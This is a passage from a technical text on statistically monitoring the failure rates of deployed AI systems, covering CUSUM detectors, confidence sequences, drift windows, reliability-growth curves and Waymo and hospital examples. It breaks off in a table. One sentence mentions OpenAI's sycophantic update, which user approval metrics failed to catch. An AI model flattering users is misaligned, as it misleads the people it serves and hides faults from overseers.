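A bound or average calculated from past data is useful only until the failure rate changes. Operators therefore need to detect changes as failures occur, which is different from testing a finished log for a trend. They also need to decide how much history an estimate should use, because many rates drift too slowly to set off any alarm.

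### A running score

The standard detector is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954. The operator chooses a baseline failure rate $\lambda_0$ and a higher rate $\lambda_1$ worth detecting, then keeps a score of how much better $\lambda_1$ fits the recent failures than $\lambda_0$ does.

Take the hospital whose error rate doubled at midyear, from one serious error per 600 drafts to one per 300. An error is twice as likely at the doubled rate, so each error adds $\ln 2 = 0.69$ to the score. A run of 600 drafts without an error has probability $e^{-1}$ at the baseline rate and $e^{-2}$ at the doubled rate, so every 600 drafts subtract 1. The score never falls below zero. In symbols, with $N(t)$ failures up to exposure $t$,

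$$U(t) = N(t)\,\ln\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0} - (\lambda_1-\lambda_0)\,t, \qquad S(t) = U(t) - \min_{s\le t}U(s),$$

and the alarm sounds when the score $S$ reaches a threshold $h$.

Suppose the score is at zero when an error raises it to 0.69. A second error 150 drafts later takes it to 1.14, and a third after another 300 drafts takes it to 1.33. Then 900 clean drafts bring it back to zero. Without the floor at zero, a long good spell would build up a large negative total, which a later bad spell would have to cancel before anyone noticed the change.

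In the rest of this section, a "gap" means the average exposure between failures at the baseline rate, which is 600 drafts in this example. On average, the score loses 0.31 per gap at the baseline rate, so it keeps returning to zero. At the doubled rate it gains an average of $2\ln 2 - 1 = 0.39$ per gap and climbs towards the threshold.

### Delay against false alarms

A lower threshold detects changes sooner but produces more false alarms. Gary Lorden formalized this trade-off in 1971 (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*). He required the average time to a false alarm to be at least $\gamma$ and measured the worst-case detection delay over all possible change times and all histories before the change. For CUSUM, the worst case occurs when the score is zero at the time the rate changes.

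Lorden proved that when false alarms are very rare, no detector can have a worst-case delay much shorter than

$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{I},$$

where $I$ is the average gain in the score per gap after the change, and that CUSUM achieves this. For a doubled rate and one false alarm per 1,000 baseline failures, the formula gives $\ln(1000)/(2\ln 2-1)$, or about 18 gaps. About 36 failures occur in that time.

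This is only the leading term, and here it is too pessimistic. For a doubling, the average times in gaps are very nearly

$$\text{to a false alarm: } 4.10\,e^h - 3.26\,h - 3.97, \qquad \text{to detection: } 2.59\,h - 1.96 + 2.06\,e^{-h},$$

provided $h$ is above about 1.5. A threshold of 5.52 gives one false alarm per 1,000 gaps and a delay of about 12 gaps, or 25 failures. The usual textbook threshold, $\ln 1000 = 6.9$, guarantees the required false-alarm rate but overshoots it. It gives one false alarm per 4,100 gaps and a delay of 16.

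No detector can improve on the 12 gaps under Lorden's criterion. El Karoui, Loisel and Salhi (2017), in *Minimax optimality in robust detection of a disorder time*, treat a proportional change in a Poisson rate, measuring both delay and false alarms in events. Figueroa-López and Ólafsson (2016), in *Change-point detection for Lévy processes*, proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal for a broad family of processes that includes this case. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) notes that the criterion is somewhat harsh because it assumes the least helpful history before the change. If the CUSUM score is already above zero when the change occurs, the alarm tends to come sooner.

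At the hospital's baseline rate, 1,000 errors would take 50 years, so that setting is needlessly strict. It would also delay detection by about 7,400 drafts, more than the 6,000 the hospital wrote between the change and the end of the year. If the hospital accepted one false alarm every five years, the average delay would fall to about four months.

### Waymo's crashes

Waymo's record to June 2026 contains 183 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, so the average gap between crashes is about 1.5 million miles. Waymo (2026) reported driving over 4 million miles a week in March. At that rate, detecting a doubling of injury crashes would take about 27 million miles, or some seven weeks, by the 18-gap approximation. The more exact figure is 18 million miles, or just under five weeks.

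The detection delay depends heavily on the size of the change. Each row below assumes a detector tuned to that row's rise in the failure rate, with one false alarm per 1,000 baseline failures. For Waymo's injury crashes, that means one false alarm in about seven years.

| Rise in the failure rate | Average delay in gaps | Failures during the delay | Delay for Waymo's injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
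| 10% | 243 | 267 | 90 weeks |
| 50% | 33 | 50 | 12 weeks |
| 100% | 12 | 25 | 5 weeks |
| 200% | 4.5 | 14 | 12 days |
| 900% | 0.6 | 6 | 1–2 days |

Serious crashes are much harder to monitor. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had, a difference of 55 crashes. Both figures fit only if Waymo had three such crashes. The average gap between them is then about 90 million miles, so 18 gaps are 1.6 billion miles, or nearly eight years at 4 million miles a week. A more exact calculation gives 1.1 billion miles, or a little over five years.

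But those delays come from allowing only one false alarm per 1,000 serious crashes, and Waymo's cars would take more than 400 years to have that many. If Waymo accepted one false alarm every seven years, as for injury crashes, the threshold would drop to about 1.9 and the average delay to 3.2 gaps, or about 17 months. An alarm would then be weak evidence of a change, because most alarms will be false if the crash rate really doubles less than once every seven years. That seems tolerable when an alarm only prompts a closer look at half a dozen crashes.

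Confirming a successful repair takes longer than detecting a doubling of the failure rate, because the evidence for a repair is mostly an absence of failures. With the same allowance for false alarms, detecting a halving of the rate takes about 28 gaps. At the rate Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in Austin before the fix, 28 gaps would be 19 school weeks, more than half a school year.

### Wrong baselines, clusters and slow ramps

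These delays apply when the operator knows the baseline rate. *Detecting Abrupt changes in Point Processes* (2025) calls the assumption that behaviour before and after the change is fully known "highly unrealistic". Not knowing the rate after the change is the smaller problem. Lorden also showed how to use the new rate that best fits the data, which adds little delay when false alarms are rare.

An error in the baseline does more damage. The hospital's baseline of one error per 600 drafts came from ten errors, so it could easily be off by 30%. If the true baseline were 30% higher than assumed, the detector with a threshold of 5.52 would give a false alarm about every 95 gaps instead of every 1,000. Waymo's baseline for serious crashes is even less certain because it comes from only three crashes.

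Clustered failures have a similar effect. If every incident produced two failures at once, the counts would have twice the Poisson variance, which is roughly what Waymo's disengagement counts had in 2017–19. The same threshold would then give a false alarm about every 104 baseline failures. Counting incidents instead of failures and resetting the threshold would restore the original false-alarm rate, but the detection delay would grow from 12 gaps to 21.

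A detector designed for sudden rises can miss a slow one. When CUSUM is tuned to detect a doubling, its score does not tend to rise until the failure rate reaches $1/\ln 2$, or about 1.44, times the baseline. If the rate rose each year by 10% of the baseline, that would take more than four years. The score of a second detector, tuned to a 50% rise, would start tending upward after a little over two years.

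Another approach builds the ramp into the score. *Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object* (2023) considers every possible starting date for the change and compares each later observation with what a change that began then should produce by that point. This works well if the operator can predict the ramp's shape, as with an approaching object, but few operators could predict how their users' habits will shift. *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes* (2023) develops methods for data whose distribution keeps changing, with examples from public-health monitoring, where an outbreak also grows after it begins.

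### Failures that nobody labels, and late reports

A detector can respond only to failures that people or software have identified. The service described earlier handles 10 million requests a day and fails once per 1,000. If software could label every failure, CUSUM could catch a doubling in about five minutes while giving one false alarm every 500 days. If reviewers check 2,000 outputs a day instead, they find two failures a day, and CUSUM would take about six days to catch the doubling at the same false-alarm rate. If failures were a hundred times rarer, the reviewers would find one every 50 days, so an operator who replaces the model every 16 days would usually do so before the reviewers had found any.

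This assumes that reviewers keep noticing the same share of failures. If that share fell from 91% to 71%, as in the earlier example of less vigilant doctors, the true failure rate could rise by 28% without setting off any detector.

Late reports add to the delay. On 12 June 2025, Waymo published its data through the end of March 2025, and on 24 June 2026, Waymo (2026) published the data through the end of March 2026. An outsider who relies on these releases therefore waits 10 to 12 weeks to learn of a crash at the end of a quarter and up to 25 weeks to learn of one at the beginning. That wait is much longer than the five weeks of driving a detector needs to detect a doubling of injury crashes. Waymo presumably learns of most crashes much sooner.

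Some labels take even longer to arrive. Waymo relies on police reports to count serious injuries, and it marks a case as unknown if it can't obtain the report by the publication date. The total is only three, so one missing report could change it substantially.

Late reports make recent weeks look safer than they were, which also pulls the score down when it should be steady. An operator can correct for this by counting only part of the recent exposure. For example, if 60% of injury reports normally arrive within a month, miles from a month ago should count at 60%, and newer miles at less.

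### Early-warning signals

Operators who can't wait for serious failures can monitor more frequent signals that tend to correlate with those failures. Pan and colleagues suggest tracking tool errors, shifts in the inputs, and cases where the system declines to answer or a person overrides it. They recommend calibrating a warning score before applying a sequential test such as CUSUM to it. They also caution that successive cases in a live system depend on one another, which violates the independence assumption behind many simple tests.

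One encouraging result comes from a 2026 study by Li, Krishnan and Padman of long conversations in which users put a language model under adversarial pressure. The study counted the first inconsistent answer as the failure and modelled how many turns passed before it. An abrupt shift in meaning sharply raised the risk of failure, and some of the statistical models could provide a warning before the first inconsistent answer.

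That evidence is about individual conversations under deliberate pressure and doesn't establish that warnings track the failure rate of a whole service. An operator could count warnings per thousand conversations, but after a new release the same warning might predict failure better or worse. A change in the inputs can also be harmless. If the hospital opened a new ward, its notes would look different, but the model might handle them just as well.

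In Waymo's figures, injury crashes are 61 times as frequent as serious ones, which makes them an attractive proxy. If a fault doubled both, the injury count would be enough to detect it in about five weeks. But if only serious crashes doubled, they would add three to a record of 183 injury crashes. No detector could pick out that 1.6% rise in a useful time.

Other proxies have missed real changes altogether. Users' approval missed the change in OpenAI's sycophantic update, and the AUC missed the one in Chakraborty's simulated hospital. The count of minor crashes is sensitive to reporting rules, which limits its use as a proxy even though such crashes are common. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, companies used to have to log a crash when a car scraped its underside while turning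 into a car park. The 2025 change in the reporting rules ended that requirement.

### The best window for a drifting rate

Using a longer window of history makes an estimate of the current failure rate less noisy but more out of date. If the rate drifts steadily, a short calculation gives the window length that best balances the two.

Let $L$ be the current failure rate, $m$ the exposure per week, $d$ the change in the rate per week and $w$ the length of the window in weeks. The window contains $mw$ of exposure, so a Poisson count gives the estimate a variance of $L/(mw)$. The average observation is $w/2$ weeks old, so the estimate is off by $dw/2$ because of the drift. The expected squared error is therefore

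$$\frac{L}{mw} + \left(\frac{dw}{2}\right)^2 .$$

Lengthening the window shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $L/(mw^2) = d^2w/2$, and so

$$w = \left(\frac{2L}{m\,d^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The table applies this to cases from earlier sections. Drift and typical error are both percentages of the current rate, and the typical error is the square root of the expected squared error.

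| Record | Drift | Best window | Failures in the window | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, injury crashes | 10% a year | 59 weeks | 158 | 10% |
| Waymo, serious crashes | 10% a year | 230 weeks | 10 | 38% |
| Hospital, 2.5 errors a month | 10% a year | 98 weeks | 57 | 16% |
| Cruise, disengagements in late 2019 | 7% a month | 23 weeks | 14 | 32% |
| Service with 10,000 failures a day | 10% a year | 2 weeks | 138,000 | 0.3% |

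If the rate of Waymo's injury crashes drifts by only 10% a year, the best window is 59 weeks, or about 235 million miles at 4 million miles a week. That is most of the company's record, so pooling nearly all of it is reasonable. With a drift of 30% a year, the best window would be 28 weeks. For serious crashes, the formula gives a window of about 920 million miles, more than three times as many as Waymo had driven, so an estimate should use the whole record and will still be poor.

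The formula needs a value for $d$, which an operator rarely knows, but a rough guess is enough. A window half the best length raises the typical error by 19%, and one twice the best length raises it by 29%, so when in doubt, it is better to make the window a little too short.

The same moving window should not supply the baseline for a change detector, because the baseline would move with the failure rate. Kreye and Sibbertsen tested a forecast fitted only once for the same reason. If Waymo's injury rate rose by 10% a year, it would always be only about 6% above its average over the last 59 weeks. A CUSUM that used that average as its baseline might never give a real warning, even after the rate had doubled. A fixed baseline from a period the operator considers acceptable avoids this.

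After a sudden change the formula no longer applies, and the window should start at the change. If the operator doesn't know the date, CUSUM can be used to estimate it. Figueroa-López and Ólafsson note that the most likely date is the last time the score was at zero. If the failure rate doubles, about 25 failures will usually have occurred by the time of the alarm, enough to estimate the new rate with an error of about 20%. This first estimate tends to be too high, because the alarm is most likely to sound when failures happen to be unusually frequent. Failures recorded after the alarm don't have this bias, so the operator should give them more weight as they accumulate.

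## What can be claimed without assuming that the rate is constant?

An alarm requires the operator to guess a baseline rate, and a moving window requires a guess about how fast the rate drifts. Some claims about a failure rate need neither guess, but they cover only the past. Any claim about next month requires an assumption about how the rate can change, and stronger assumptions allow more precise claims.

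### Building a confidence sequence from two bets

Let $p_t$ be the chance that draft $t$ contains a serious error, given everything that happened before it. This chance can vary from draft to draft and can depend on earlier errors. Its average over the first $n$ drafts is $\bar p_n = \frac1n\sum_{t\le n} p_t$. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval for $\bar p_n$ after every draft, and the chance that all of these intervals are correct is at least 95%. An ordinary 95% interval is valid only for a single calculation planned in advance. If counts are large and someone recalculates it every month for a year, the chance that at least one of the twelve intervals misses $\bar p_n$ is about one in five.

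One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on errors. The gambler's money doubles whenever a draft contains a serious error, but a fee on every draft multiplies it by $e^{-p_t}$. On average, a draft multiplies the money by $(1+p_t)e^{-p_t}$, which is never more than 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. After $N$ errors in $n$ drafts, the gambler has $2^N e^{-n\bar p_n}$ dollars.

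Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a gambler in such a game has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever turning one dollar into 40. So with a probability of at least 97.5%, $2^N e^{-n\bar p_n}$ stays below 40 forever, which puts a lower limit on $\bar p_n$. A second gambler, who bets on clean drafts, supplies the upper limit. This gambler's money halves with every error and grows by a factor of $e^{p_t/2}$ with every draft. Together they give

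$$\frac{N\ln 2 - \ln 40}{n} \;<\; \bar p_n \;<\; \frac{2\,(N\ln 2 + \ln 40)}{n}$$

for every $n$ at once, with a probability of at least 95%.

The table applies this to the hospital whose error rate doubled at midyear and to a hospital ten times as large. Rates are per 1,000 drafts.

| Drafts | Errors | Pooled rate | Ordinary 95% interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 10 | 1.7 | 0.8–3.1 | 0.5–3.5 |
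| 12,000 | 30 | 2.5 | 1.7–3.6 | 1.4–4.1 |
| 120,000 | 300 | 2.5 | 2.2–2.8 | 1.7–3.5 |

At 30 errors, being able to check the interval after every draft makes it about 40% wider. At 300 errors the difference is much larger, because these two gamblers bet in the same way however much data there is. Their interval always extends at least from 0.69 to 1.39 times the pooled rate. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, solve this by dividing the starting money among many gamblers with different bet sizes, or by joining bets suited to different sample sizes. The resulting intervals shrink towards zero width, and one version stays within twice the width of ordinary intervals even as the sample grows 100,000-fold.

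### An average of past chances

The individual chances $p_t$ affect the gamblers' money only through their sum, so the argument holds even if they differ. Howard and colleagues write that the approach "requires neither independence nor a common mean". It doesn't require ergodicity either, because $\bar p_n$ is an average over the one history that happened, not over all the histories that could have.

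But $\bar p_n$ gives no information about the future failure rate. For the larger hospital, a good confidence sequence would narrow around the year's average of 2.5, even though the current rate is 3.3. Even if the next draft were certain to contain an error, $\bar p_n$ would rise by less than 1 in 100,000.

Some betting methods do need a constant rate. In *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) set up a separate game for each possible value of the mean and let the gambler change the stakes as data arrive. They rule out a value once the gambler in its game has 20 times the starting money. This gives narrower intervals if every observation has the same expected value. But if the rate doubles at midyear, the gambler in the game for 2.5 can win by betting on clean drafts early and on errors later. With enough data, the method could rule out every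 value, including the true average. The gamblers above can't exploit the change because their bets never vary.

### Monitoring a deployed model

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) uses confidence sequences to raise an alarm when a deployed model's error rate rises too far. Before release, the operator tests the model to get an upper bound on its normal error rate, then adds a tolerance to set the highest acceptable level. During use, the operator updates a lower bound on the running average of the error rate and sounds the alarm if that bound exceeds the acceptable level. If the running average never exceeds that level, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most, say, 5%, whereas CUSUM is certain to give one eventually.

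However, a long good record delays the alarm. Suppose a model makes 1 serious error per 1,000 drafts for a year, then 5 per 1,000, and the hospital tolerates 3. If the model writes drafts at a steady pace, the running average takes another year to reach 3, and the alarm comes even later. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore also describe starting a new test at every time point and responding to the first alarm. This detects changes sooner but gives up the lifetime limit on false alarms.

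Their method monitors one fixed model and needs correct labels. Recent work relaxes both conditions. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends the method to models that adapt during use, and includes alarms that don't need labels. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) covers language-model services whose operators change the configuration, for example by moving a threshold. It tests the single claim that every configuration used over the whole deployment keeps its error rate within its certified allowance. The operator has to fix the configuration and the allowance before the next question arrives.

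*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) runs a betting game for each of many possible decision thresholds and drops those whose risk has proved too high. If no threshold remains, adjusting the threshold won't be enough and the model needs a larger update.

Human labels are often the scarcest resource. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human labels with many from an automated judge, such as another language model. Suppose the judge flags 60 of 10,000 drafts that no doctor has read, or 6 per 1,000. In another 2,000 drafts, the judge flags 12 and doctors find 5 real errors, so the judge overstates the rate by 3.5 per 1,000. Subtracting this from 6 gives a corrected estimate of 2.5 per 1,000.

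The limit on false alarms holds however poor the judge is, because the doctors' labels correct its bias. A good judge makes the estimate more precise. In the paper's experiments, which included monitoring a language model, the combined method raised alarms sooner than human labels alone. The drafts the doctors read must be a random sample from the same period as the others. If doctors read mostly the difficult cases, the correction will be wrong.

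### Controlling errors under any sequence of events

No method can guarantee a limit below 100% on tomorrow's failure rate without making assumptions. Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, proves this for a closely related problem, and the reasoning carries over. Suppose two deployments have identical logs up to tonight. In one the failure rate stays the same, and in the other a faulty release makes every draft wrong from tomorrow. No calculation on the log can distinguish them, so an interval that is valid for both has to include a failure rate of 100%.

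An operator can still control errors over the long run by reacting to them. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced a rule for this in 2021, called adaptive conformal inference. Suppose a hospital's AI system predicts a range for the number of patients who will arrive each day, and the number should fall outside the range on only 10% of days. The system calculates each range from its past errors, using a nominal miss rate $\alpha_t$, and a lower $\alpha_t$ gives a wider range. With $Z_t=1$ for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule is

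$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - Z_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the 10% target and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the system reacts. With $\gamma = 0.01$, every miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009 and every success raises it by 0.001.

If $\alpha_t$ reaches zero or less, the range includes every possible number and can't miss, so $\alpha_t$ never falls below $-\gamma$. Adding up the rule over $n$ days, starting from $\alpha_1=\alpha$, then gives

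$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n Z_t \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{\alpha+\gamma}{\gamma n}.$$

At these settings, the number of misses can never exceed the 10% allowance by more than 11. The bound holds for any sequence of events, even one an opponent chose to defeat the system, because it follows from arithmetic, without any assumptions about probability.

A long-run miss rate of 10% still allows long bad spells. The predictions could succeed for 450 days, miss for the next 50, and repeat this forever, and the long-run miss rate would be exactly 10%. During each good spell, $\alpha_t$ climbs from 0.10 to 0.55 and the ranges narrow, so when conditions change it can take 50 misses to make them wide enough again. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.1 would limit any run of misses to about a dozen, but the width of the ranges would vary much more from day to day.

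For failures such as serious errors in drafts, the rule works only if the operator has a control that can prevent all of them. A hospital could vary the share of drafts that get a second reading, provided second readers catch every error. It would also have to find out about errors in the drafts that didn't get a second reading, which is hard if nobody looks at those drafts again.

Fang also points out that the bound counts only the misses that happened, so a run of luck can make unreliable predictions look good. Fang's method adds the margin of a confidence sequence to the count of misses before applying the rule. With high probability, this keeps the running average of the true chances of a miss below the target at all times. But the system must sometimes withhold a useful range. With a 10% target, it can't safely give one until the tenth prediction, because a single certain miss before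 then would push the average above 10%.

Fang also provides a version for recent performance, such as the last 100 predictions. But if the window has a fixed length, the ranges remain wider than they would otherwise need to be, no matter how long the system runs. A hospital that wants a guarantee for every month, not just for the system's whole life, will have to accept many uninformative predictions.

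### A limit on how fast the rate can change

Suppose the failure rate can change by at most $d$ from one month to the next. The rate $j$ months ago is then within $jd$ of next month's rate. Averaging this over the last $w$ months gives a maximum gap of $d(w+1)/2$. If $L$ and $U$ are the 95% limits for the average rate over those months, the interval for next month's rate is

$$L - \frac{d(w+1)}{2} \quad\text{to}\quad U + \frac{d(w+1)}{2}.$$

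The operator can take $L$ and $U$ from the exact Poisson interval, since it is valid for an average of changing rates as long as failures are independent. The operator should choose $w$ before looking at the counts.

The results below are for a hospital that writes 1,000 drafts a month and has averaged 2.5 serious errors a month. All limits and both values of $d$ are in errors per 1,000 drafts.

| Months used | Errors | Limits for the past average | Next month, $d=0.02$ | Next month, $d=0.1$ |
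|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1.2–4.6 | 1.1–4.6 | 0.9–4.8 |
| 12 | 30 | 1.7–3.6 | 1.6–3.7 | 1.0–4.2 |
| 24 | 60 | 1.9–3.2 | 1.7–3.5 | 0.7–4.5 |

A longer history helps only when drift is slow, as with the best window in the previous section. That window minimised the typical error under steady drift, whereas these intervals allow for the worst drift that $d$ permits. These intervals are for the rate, but the number of errors in a single month will vary more widely by chance.

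The best source for $d$ is knowledge of how the system can change. In an earlier example, the model made 1 serious error per 1,000 drafts from tidy notes and 9 per 1,000 from messy ones. If the hospital adds wards slowly enough that the share of messy notes rises by at most one percentage point a month, the change in notes can raise the error rate by at most $0.01\times8 = 0.08$ per 1,000 drafts each month.

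A staged release also limits $d$, but the limit is less useful. Suppose tests show that a new model makes at most 10 serious errors per 1,000 drafts. Moving 1% of drafts to it each month raises the overall rate by at most 0.1 per 1,000 each month, but moving all of them would take more than eight years. At 10% a month, $d$ is 1.0 and the interval is far too wide to use. The hospital would do better to count the new model's errors separately.

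Setting $d$ to the largest change in the log is circular, because it assumes that future changes will be no larger than past ones. No value of $d$ can be confirmed from the log, and there is often too little data to reject a wrong one. When the hospital's error rate doubled at midyear, it rose by 1.7 per 1,000 in a single month, 17 times the larger $d$ in the table. With $d=0.1$, the averages for the two half-years could differ by at most 0.6. The actual difference was 1.7, but with only 30 errors that is 1.2 standard errors above the maximum, too little to reject $d=0.1$.

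### Reliability growth and its extrapolation

A trend model assumes more than a speed limit. It specifies the shape of the curve that the failure rate follows, which allows a forecast many months ahead. Software engineers have long used such curves, called reliability-growth models, to describe how failures become rarer as testers find and fix faults. In the Musa–Okumoto model, for example, the rate after time $t$ is

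$$\lambda(t) = \frac{\lambda_0}{1+kt},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting rate and $k$ sets how quickly it falls.

Models like this assume that the failure rate approaches zero with enough testing. Hong and colleagues doubt this holds for AI, because an AI system depends more on its surroundings than ordinary software does and may have errors that nobody can remove. They describe a 1990 proposal by Bastani and Chen that adds a constant failure rate to a declining one. If the decline is exponential, the rate is $\lambda(t) = ae^{-bt} + c$, which never falls below $c$.

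A forecast depends heavily on whether there is such a floor. Cruise's fitted disengagement rate fell by 7% a month, from about 0.241 to 0.046 per 1,000 miles over the 24 months to November 2019. The table extends three curves that match those starting and ending rates. The floor of 0.02 is invented.

| Curve | November 2019 | Two years later | Five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential fall to zero | 0.046 | 0.008 | 0.0006 |
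| Musa–Okumoto | 0.046 | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| Exponential fall to a floor of 0.02 | 0.046 | 0.023 | 0.020 |

The two exponential curves never differ by more than about 9% during the 24 months, which is too small a difference to detect with 154 disengagements. But five years later their forecasts differ by a factor of 33. The usual confidence interval for the slope doesn't include this uncertainty, because its calculation assumes that the shape of the curve is known.

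Hong and colleagues report that a spline, a smooth curve made by joining short pieces, followed Waymo's disengagements more closely than the standard growth curves did. But a closer fit doesn't establish what the rate will do next, because a curve that can bend anywhere in the record could also bend just after it ends. Even the direction of a trend can depend on the analysis. The growth curve that fitted Waymo's record best showed the disengagement rate falling, whereas Pan and colleagues couldn't distinguish the trend from zero once they allowed for overdispersion.

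Pan and colleagues recommend including the software version in the model, along with changes to the system's tools, memory and documents. A simple form is

$$\log\lambda(t) = \alpha + \beta t + \gamma_v,$$

where $\beta$ is the steady trend and $\gamma_v$ is the effect of version $v$. They would treat even an AI system's changes to itself as repairs, each with its own version number, and compare failures before and after.

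This model works well for judging a past release if there are enough failures before and after it. But versions usually replace one another in order, so the estimate of $\beta$ depends entirely on changes in the failure rate within each version's period of use. A version in service for 16 days gives little evidence of such changes. The next version's $\gamma_v$ is also unknown, and the log's only evidence about it comes from the small sample of past releases.

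### Switching between known states

Some failure rates rise and fall instead of following a trend. Wang and Rachev (2026) model this in *Operating Imperfect AI*, using a service that handles tasks automatically or passes them to human experts. The AI's reliability moves at random between a fixed set of states, and the chance of each move depends only on the current state, so the states form a Markov chain. They assume that the chain is ergodic, which means that in the long run the system spends a fixed share $\pi_\theta$ of its time in each state $\theta$, wherever it starts.

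In their simulation, a content-moderation system has a stable state, which lasts 20 minutes on average, and a drift state, which lasts 5 minutes and doubles the expected cost of automating any given task. It therefore spends 20% of its time in the drift state. If it is in that state now, the chance that it will be there $h$ minutes from now is

$$0.2 + 0.8\,e^{-0.25h},$$

which is 43% after five minutes and 21% after twenty. The current state is informative for a few minutes, and after that the best forecast is the long-run average. A single constant rate would miss this difference.

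An operator can also use the model to decide when to send a task to a human expert. Wang and Rachev prove that the best policy does so when the task's risk score passes a threshold. The threshold rises when the experts have a backlog and, under a further condition, falls when the AI is in a worse state.

| Policy | Average cost | Severe error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold | 58.37 | 40.85% |
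| Adjusts to the backlog only | 27.00 | 4.65% |
| Adjusts to the backlog and the state | 26.05 | 2.54% |

Adjusting to the backlog accounts for nearly all of the cost reduction. Knowing the reliability state lowers the cost by only another 3.5% but cuts severe errors by 45%, which may matter more.

Another result sets a minimum for staffing. If safety requires experts to see at least $\lambda_{\min}(\theta)$ tasks a minute in state $\theta$, they must be able to handle more than

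$$\sum_\theta \pi_\theta\,\lambda_{\min}(\theta)$$

a minute, or the backlog will grow without limit. The simulation has five experts who each handle 1.2 tasks a minute, or 6 in total (the paper mistakenly gives 7.5). Suppose they must see 4 tasks a minute in the stable state and 9 in the drift state. The average is 5, so they can keep up. If the system spent half its time in the drift state, the average would be 6.5 and they couldn't.

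The result therefore depends on $\pi_\theta$, so the model still assumes a form of stationarity. The failure rate can change, but only according to fixed rules. Under these rules, the system always returns to its stable state eventually, and drift is as frequent next year as this year. The model doesn't cover a new release that permanently changes the error rate. It also doesn't cover a fault that lasts until someone repairs it, unless similar faults and repairs keep recurring at a steady rate.

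Estimating $\pi_\theta$ also requires a log with many changes of state. The simulation runs for 10,000 minutes, enough for about 400 spells of drift, but a hospital whose model had two bad spells last year has only those two to estimate from. Wang and Rachev's controller is also always given the current state, whereas a real operator has to infer it from noisy signals.

The model also cannot estimate the failure rate in a state that the system has never visited, as with the peso problem in economics. The model is most convincing for short disturbances that recur often, such as daily peaks in load.

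### Assumptions and claims

| Method | What it assumes about the failure rate | What an operator can claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence sequence | Nothing | The average chance of failure so far lies between two limits, however often anyone looks | No limit on the next period's rate |
| Adaptive conformal inference | Nothing, but the operator needs a control that can prevent every failure | The long-run share of failures will be close to the target or below it | Allows long bad spells |
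| Bounded drift | It changes by at most $d$ per period | The next period's rate lies in a stated interval | The log can't confirm $d$ |
| Reliability growth | It follows a curve of known shape | A forecast for as long as the curve holds | Curves that fit equally well can give very different forecasts |
| Switching regimes | It moves between known states under fixed rules | The probability of each state in the next period, and the long-run average rate | Excludes permanent changes and new states |

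## Can copies, replays and other deployments stand in for a longer history?

The switching model assumes that the system is ergodic, and no general test can check this from a single log. But an AI operator has sources of evidence that an economist lacks, because a saved model can run again, in many places at once, or on someone else's premises.

### What no test on one log can settle

Suppose a hospital's notes are either permanently tidy or permanently messy, as in the earlier example, so the process isn't ergodic. A second hospital is the same except that it switches between tidy and messy about once in a thousand years, which makes its process ergodic. The second hospital has a 99% chance of not switching during a ten-year log, and its log is then exactly what the first hospital would have produced. A test that wrongly rejects ergodicity for the second hospital at most 5% of the time can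 therefore correctly reject it for the first at most 6% of the time. If the second hospital switches about once in a million years instead, that limit is barely above 5%.

Loh (2024), in *Approximation with ergodic processes and testability*, proved that this argument works for every stationary series. Over any finite stretch, both ergodic and non-ergodic processes can approximate the series arbitrarily closely. However long the log, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore can't guarantee more than a 5% chance of detecting any non-ergodic process, which is no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

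This is less serious than it sounds for an operator who cares about one deployment. Like Valadier, Ryabko (2019) points out in *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series* that anyone who observes a stationary process is in effect observing an ergodic one.

The vendor's problem is harder. Ryabko proved that, for stationary ergodic processes in general, no amount of data may be enough to decide whether two histories come from the same process. Averages can converge arbitrarily slowly, so two logs may differ for a very long time even if the same process produced them. This problem disappears if drafts are independent. In that case, 12 errors in one hospital's 12,000 drafts and 108 in another's are clear evidence that the rates differ, but this conclusion depends on the independence assumption as well as the counts.

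Ergodicity can be tested under stronger assumptions. In *A Consistent Test of Stationary-Ergodicity* (1992, revised 1993), Domowitz and El-Gamal assume that the process is Markov, like the switching model, and that its law of motion is known, so a computer can simulate it from any starting point. Their test draws two starting distributions at random, simulates many runs from each, stops every run at a random time, and compares the two sets of final states. If the process is ergodic, the two sets look alike because the starting point stops mattering. In their non-ergodic example, a value that starts below 0.5 stays below it forever, so the sets remain different.

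The same economists later proposed a test for observed series in *A Consistent Nonparametric Test of Ergodicity for Time Series with Applications*. It doesn't need a known law of motion, but Loh notes that it is meant for Markov series. The test is designed not to reject a process that changes over time but remains ergodic, so passing it is not evidence that a failure rate is constant.

### Replaying logged inputs

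The first of those tests works by restarting the process. This is impossible with an economy, but an operator can restart a model and give it the same inputs as before.

Suppose the hospital's error rate rises from 2.5 to 4.0 per 1,000 drafts in July, when a new model arrives and a new ward opens. The log alone can't separate the two causes. The hospital can run the new model on June's notes and the old model on July's, with these invented results:

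| Errors per 1,000 drafts | June's notes | July's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2.5 | 5.0 |
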